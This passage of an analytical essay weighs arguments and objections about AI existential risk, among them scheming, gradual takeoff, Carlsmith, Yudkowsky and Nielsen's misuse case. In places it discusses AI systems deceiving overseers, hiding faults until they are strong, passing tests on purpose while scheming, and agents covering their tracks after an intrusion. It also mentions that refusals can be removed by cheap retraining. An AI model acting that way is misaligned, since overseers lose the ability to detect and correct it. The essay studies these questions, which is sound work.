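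Belrose and Pope do discuss this argument later in the essay, because Carlsmith had mentioned it in his comments on a draft. They reply that there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to memorize its training data, yet networks mostly don't. This is a fair answer if the argument relies only on there being "lots of ways". However, researchers found out that networks were learning the rule instead of memorizing by testing them on new problems. A schemer would pass such tests on purpose, so the tests can't rule out scheming as easily.

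The larger problem is how far Belrose and Pope generalize. They say they have surveyed the main arguments for scheming, but Carlsmith replied that they hadn't. One commenter offered an argument that doesn't involve counting. Job applicants, politicians and people taking tests often misrepresent themselves to get ahead, so we should at least consider that AIs under similar pressure might do the same. That doesn't show scheming is likely, but it suggests that 0.1% is too confident. The title goes further, since people can worry about AI doom without expecting AIs to scheme. The essay refutes a real argument well, but its conclusion turns that argument into a weak man by treating it as the whole case.

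The simple argument isn't a hollow man. A reviewer of the essay noticed it in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The supplement's answer to why an AI would pursue anything other than what it was trained to pursue is "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." The reviewer thought this proved too much. In one experiment, an AI learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin. Many stranger habits would also have fitted those games, but the AI didn't learn them.

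*Counting arguments in AI safety*, another forum post, returned to the subject in May 2026. It gives the example of arguing that an AI's goals will fall somewhere in a vast space, and that only a tiny part of that space is compatible with our survival. Unlike the simplest version, this argument applies only if we have no good reason to expect training to favor that part. Critics can answer it by giving such a reason, and proponents can no longer say that the condition was obvious all along.

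### Charges of misreading go back a decade

In August 2015, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, began a list of replies to critics, covering only criticism published after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in September 2014. He planned to keep adding to it. The list, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015), links to 19 replies and a parody. Nine of the replies are by Muehlhauser, and others are by Yudkowsky, Russell, Bensinger and Häggström.

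Muehlhauser put a short label after each reply to show what he thought it was about. Six are labeled "malevolence confusion", including replies to the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker. This presumably means that the critic thought the worry was about AI that hates us, when proponents worry about AI that pursues some other goal and doesn't care what happens to us. Three more are labeled "consciousness confusion", one of them with a question mark. So in nearly half of the replies, the critic is accused of misunderstanding the worry.

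Most of the other labels name subjects on which people could simply disagree, such as timelines, which come up in seven replies. A critic who thinks superintelligence is centuries away may have understood Bostrom and still see no reason to start work now. The list also gives only the proponents' side, so it shows that they made these charges but not that the charges were fair.

Muehlhauser had a good rule for what to include. He declined a reader's suggestion of another essay because he wanted replies that engage a specific critic in some detail, not ones that answer what "people generally say". That rule makes it much harder to invent hollow men. Anyone who doubts that Pinker was confused about malevolence can read Pinker and then Häggström's reply.

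A later reader wanted him to organize the list by argument instead of by author. That would have helped people who wanted to know whether a particular objection works, but it would also have made it easier to combine several critics' views into a position none of them held.

### Reconstructing the critics

Philosophers had the same difficulty when they tried to assess the skeptics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that critics of the risk case get plenty of media attention, but hardly any have set out their position systematically in academic work. Müller and Cannon were a rare exception. Somebody therefore had to look for the skeptics' premises, as Chalmers had done for the proponents' in 2023.

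Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three arguments from editorials, blog posts, interviews and other public remarks. They call the arguments the Distraction Argument, the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They say that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" than with giving each line of thought a clear form, and that they don't attribute the premises to anyone they mention.

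The Distraction Argument shows what this approach gains and loses. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussions of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposals on what AI might do in the future.

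The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now. The conclusion follows from the premises, so what remains is to check the evidence for them. On the first effect, Swoboda and colleagues find that investment did rise, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both the investment and the worry. They add that investors' money could also pay for work on present harms. Critics who rely on the claim about hype should answer these objections, which are good ones.

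But judging by the paper's summaries, the four effects come from different people. The points about investment and executives come from a *Nature* editorial, and most of what the argument says about companies and politicians comes from a blog post by Thorstad. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru mainly doubts the motives of people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn about AI. Joining the effects into one premise makes the argument easier to refute, because the premise is false if any one of the effects doesn't occur. A skeptic who cares only about politicians' attention could accept everything Swoboda and colleagues say about investment without giving up any of their own argument.

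They also leave out the *Noema* critics' simpler version, which assumes only that governments have limited attention and that present harms deserve more of it. It does not depend on the claims about hype, executives or corporate strategy.

None of this makes the paper a straw man, because Swoboda and colleagues warn readers that the arguments are reconstructions. The paper would become one if someone cited it as a refutation of Gebru.

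They were less careful with Carlsmith, a proponent. They write that he doesn't define existential risk and is concerned with disempowerment that ends in human extinction. But his report adopts Ord's definition, and its last two premises are about people permanently losing power, whether or not they survive.

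## Which text should a critic answer?

Critics should decide which conclusion they want to dispute before choosing a text, because the same objection can seriously weaken one version of the case for AI risk but barely affect another. A good test case is the objection that AI improves gradually, so people will find and fix mistakes in weak systems before any system is strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Garfinkel and Collier have both made versions of this objection.

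### One objection, five texts

"Gradually" can mean that each new system is only slightly better than the last, or that the whole process takes many years. Shah and colleagues assume only the first in their 2025 plan for Google DeepMind, since they put no limit on how fast ability rises in calendar time. If AI did most of the research, developers might produce a slightly better model every week instead of every six months. They could still learn a lot about the next model from the current one, but they would have only a week to fix any problems they found.

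To judge whether progress could run away like this, Shah and colleagues use a ratio from economics, *r* = λ/β, where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers and *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the one before. The best data come from computer chess and give an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In other areas of software the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Runaway growth is possible on this evidence but far from established. A critic whose argument depends on progress taking many years has to argue for that separately.

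The objection undercuts the forecast of a fast or moderate takeoff in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and with it the route to a single dominant AI. It only weakens his broader conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome, because a critic who expects people to fix the mistakes is describing how they would avoid that default. Bostrom could also reply that an AI may hide its faults until it is strong. Carlsmith points out that an AI could start hiding them early even if progress is gradual, because an AI that understands what it would gain from power may soon understand what it would lose if people noticed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to cover their tracks and people found out anyway, which is some evidence of a period when AIs try to hide their misbehavior but can't yet do it reliably.

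The objection doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try, because more practice beforehand doesn't give us a second chance. It does challenge items 12 to 14 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky argues that some problems won't appear until AI is dangerous, and that others will come back after a first patch. One of his examples is an AI that deliberately makes itself look more aligned than it is. He guesses, admittedly from ignorance, that around half of the problems would first appear after this one. Models already deceive their overseers in some tests. If his guess is right, developers can now study roughly half of the problems in fairly weak systems, and the rest are still to come.

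Yudkowsky accepts that developers could deliberately provoke problems before they would otherwise arise. He doubts that they would foresee all the dangerous ones, or that their solutions would still work on stronger systems. The objection makes his near-certainty harder to justify, but nobody can work out by how much, because he never explains how the items combine.

In Carlsmith's report the objection hits premise 5, that AI power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone. He saw it coming, quotes Garfinkel making it, and gives three replies:

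- Noticing a problem isn't the same as solving it. Developers who penalize an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect.
- More capable AIs will make fewer visible mistakes whether or not they are safe, so people may think they have fixed a problem when they haven't.
- Some developers may go ahead even when everyone knows about the problem. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on it in the 1980s, and the climate is still getting worse.

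A critic who still expects people to cope might lower premise 5 from 40% to 10%, which would cut Carlsmith's original estimate from about 5% to 1.3%. But Carlsmith already allowed for people reacting to early failures when he chose 40%, so the critic has to show that he gave their reactions too little weight.

The objection weakens *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* most, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim near-certainty. It challenges their claim that lessons from weaker AIs won't be enough. Max Harms of MIRI, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, compares the gradualists' hope to a video game in which you practice on weak enemies before you face the boss. He sees some truth in it, but thinks that practicing on AIs that can't take over the world isn't an attempt at aligning one that can. A commenter on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* suggests the difference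 might matter because an AI that is confident it could take over has an incentive to turn on us that a weaker one lacks.

That makes the last step dangerous, but not almost certain to fail. Collier also expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't take over alone, and thinks a lot depends on what people do while AIs are in that range. Lawfare's review lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open. At least until the authors close that gap, the claim that failure is nearly certain doesn't hold, though the claim that superintelligence would be very dangerous still does.

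Unlike the others, Shah and colleagues agree with the part of the objection about small steps. They report that researchers can predict scores on broad tests to within about 20 percentage points when computing power rises tenfold. They also found only a few tasks on which a new model jumped from guessing to more than 90% correct. If the objection were wrong on this point, their plan to test and repair each generation of AI would be at risk of failing.

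Critics can't take the whole objection from them, though. Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work. Yudkowsky's main claim is about superintelligence.

| Text | What the objection hits | What happens to the conclusion | What the author could reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | A fast or moderate takeoff | A single dominant AI becomes much less likely; the broader warning weakens | An AI may hide its faults until it is strong |
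| *AGI Ruin* | Items 12 to 14, on problems that appear late | Near-certainty weakens by an unknown amount | We still get only one critical try |
| Carlsmith's report | Premise 5, and to some extent premise 4 | The estimate falls in proportion | The estimate already allows for people correcting mistakes |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The claim that earlier lessons won't be enough | Near-certainty falls; serious danger stands | Testing an AI that can't take over differs from testing one that can |
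| Shah and colleagues | Nothing, because they assume small steps | Stands | Small steps are what make testing and repair possible |

Carlsmith's report is the best place to make this objection, because he answers it in detail and readers can see from his numbers how much depends on it. The 2025 book is easier to refute, but refuting it would show only that Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident, and someone who puts the risk at 30% could agree with that.

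### Five methods and what they cost

The safest method is to answer one author and claim to have answered only that author. Collier did this with the 2025 book. She deliberately said little about her own beliefs, and says she doesn't think we will definitely be fine, only that there is a strong argument that we *might* be. Many readers told her they didn't know what her position was, and she said this was probably a rhetorical mistake on her part. A critic can avoid this confusion by saying in a sentence or two how large they think the risk is.

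A critic who wants to answer several authors at once can attack a premise they share, as Thorstad does with instrumental convergence. But authors who seem to share a premise may need stronger or weaker versions of it. Yudkowsky and Soares need it to be nearly certain that AI will have goals that are bad for us, whereas Carlsmith gives his alignment premise a probability of only 40%. Showing that good goals are quite likely would therefore refute Yudkowsky and Soares but not Carlsmith, who already believes this.

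It is also hard to be sure who holds the shared premise. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* names Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky and Bostrom as having favorably discussed the argument from capable AIs with bad goals. Nathan Young, who helped compile the list, was only 80% confident that each person named would have endorsed the argument at the time. If those probabilities are independent, the chance that all four would have endorsed it is about 41% (0.8^4).

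The same list makes it possible to answer the arguments one at a time. It gives premises for each argument, with a few counterarguments:

- *Competent non-aligned agents*: AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare become capable enough to get their way.
- *Second species*: we dominate other animals because of our superior abilities, so AIs with better ones would dominate us.
- *Loss of control via inferiority*: we hand over most decisions because AIs make them better.
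- *Loss of control via speed*: events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.
- *Human non-alignment*: AI gives some people the power to create a future that the rest of us would consider catastrophic.
- *Catastrophic tools*: AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and lets more people use them.
- *Powerful black boxes*: nobody understands how these systems work, so powerful ones may do enormous harm by accident.
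- *Multi-agent dynamics*: AI intensifies the kind of competition that leaves everybody worse off.
- *Large impacts*: AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks.
- *Expert opinion*: the median estimates of several groups of experts and forecasters give extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of 0.4% to 5%.

This helps a critic avoid attacking a mixture of arguments that nobody believes. For example, anyone defending the second species argument has to explain why elephants haven't come to dominate beetles, despite being much more intelligent. The argument from catastrophic tools doesn't have that problem, because it doesn't involve one species dominating another.

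The ten arguments on AI Impacts' list aren't independent. Several describe the same disaster using different concepts, so a critic who refutes the second species argument may find the same worry in the argument about competent non-aligned agents. The short versions also leave out what convinces many people. One worried reader said that none of the ten explained the worry very well. Another thought the counterarguments were consistently bad and suggested better ones, such as that today's models already understand human motives quite well. A third complained that the list doesn't separate whether an existential catastrophe is possible from whether it is likely.

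AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll that tried these arguments on the American public. In the main round, each of 500 people read one argument without its counterarguments. Afterwards, 20% raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

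In an earlier round that did print the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. Even a few lines of weak criticism can apparently change readers' minds. Critics who answer one-paragraph arguments may therefore persuade an audience without answering anything that persuaded a proponent.

A critic can also reconstruct the argument and ask proponents to check it, as Müller and Cannon did on a forum. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the 2025 book: a superintelligent AI could destroy us, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. It adds two implicit premises that the book barely defends. Harms, a colleague of the book's authors, accepted Wildeford's summary of it, so he and Collier quickly agreed that their main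 disagreement was about whether we get only one try.

Checking takes time, and a colleague's approval isn't the same as the authors'. Proponents may also change the text in response, which is good for the debate but can leave a critic's finished essay out of date. This nearly happened with *The Problem*, a summary of the case that MIRI posted on LessWrong. A commenter made a stronger version of the gradual-progress objection, arguing that if AIs about as good as people exist for several years before much better ones, people will have the earlier AIs to help them build superintelligence. The reply was that this was a particularly bad place to exaggerate, and that the text now seemed to need a rewrite.

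Finally, critics can state their own view without answering a particular text. In his "non-review", Barak gives quick reactions to the 2025 book and sends readers to two of his own essays, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* and *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, for more of his views on alignment. A critic who doesn't discuss a text can't be accused of misreading it. But readers have to work out which of its premises he rejects, and proponents can easily ignore him. This method suits critics who have a positive account of how AI will go well, not those who only have objections.

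### An argument that doesn't need misalignment

Each of the five texts in the table either focuses on AI with the wrong goals or treats it as one of the main dangers. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be an existential risk even if developers solved that problem. He worries about the power that such systems would provide, whether people or machines end up using it.

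Nielsen starts with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design and help release a deadly virus. Developers will presumably train it to refuse, but Nielsen argues that refusals are easy to remove. In one study, researchers retrained an openly available model for a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents. Armed forces and some open-source developers won't want the restrictions at all. He thinks the restrictions are inherently unstable, because finding out how the world works is a clear goal, while people will always disagree about which discoveries an AI should withhold.

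The argument then depends on what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of us. The idea is a more extreme variant of Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which also allows for expensive technologies. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen worries that one may exist, and that superintelligence could find it much sooner than we would and put it within reach of people who would use it but now lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s, and its attacks killed dozens of people.

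The gradual-progress objection works differently here because the AI that helps the cultist has done what its user asked, so there may be no mistake in its goals for developers to find. Nielsen considers a related reply, which he calls the best one skeptics have. Humanity has usually allowed new technologies and dealt with the problems as they arose, as it did with the hole in the ozone layer. He expects this to keep working in the short term, but doubts that institutions will adapt fast enough later.

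His example of fire shows how expensive such adaptation can be. Anyone can start a fire for almost nothing, but in 2014 Americans spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire, after people had been improving their defenses for millennia. The example also gives the skeptics some support, because we do survive fires.

Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work makes things worse. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a huge commercial success, which helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) are more moderate. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, they argue that misaligned AI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They agree that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse, but argue that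 alignment doesn't have to do so in principle. Their view seems more plausible than Nielsen's, since an AI that nobody can control could also find a recipe for ruin.

Critics can attack Nielsen's argument on several grounds. He can't show that a recipe for ruin exists, and says that he and an acquaintance he greatly respects have opposite hunches about whether one does. AI could help defenders as well as attackers. He also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people but leave humanity in control of its future. These objections are unrelated to instrumental convergence, scheming and the other ideas critics usually attack.

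Refuting every text about misalignment would therefore leave Nielsen's argument intact. Suppose someone puts the risk from misaligned AI at 5% and the risk from dangerous knowledge at another 3% (the numbers are invented). A perfect answer to Carlsmith would lower the total from 8% to 3%, which is a big improvement but still frightening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds the possibility that whoever controls superintelligence uses it to take over, which an obedient AI would make easier.

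Nielsen has noticed the same mistake in conversation, where people who find a machine takeover implausible often dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. A critic who has answered Carlsmith well can say that misaligned AI probably won't disempower us. But to say that AI poses no serious existential risk, they would also have to show that we could cope with what an obedient superintelligence might teach someone who would misuse it.
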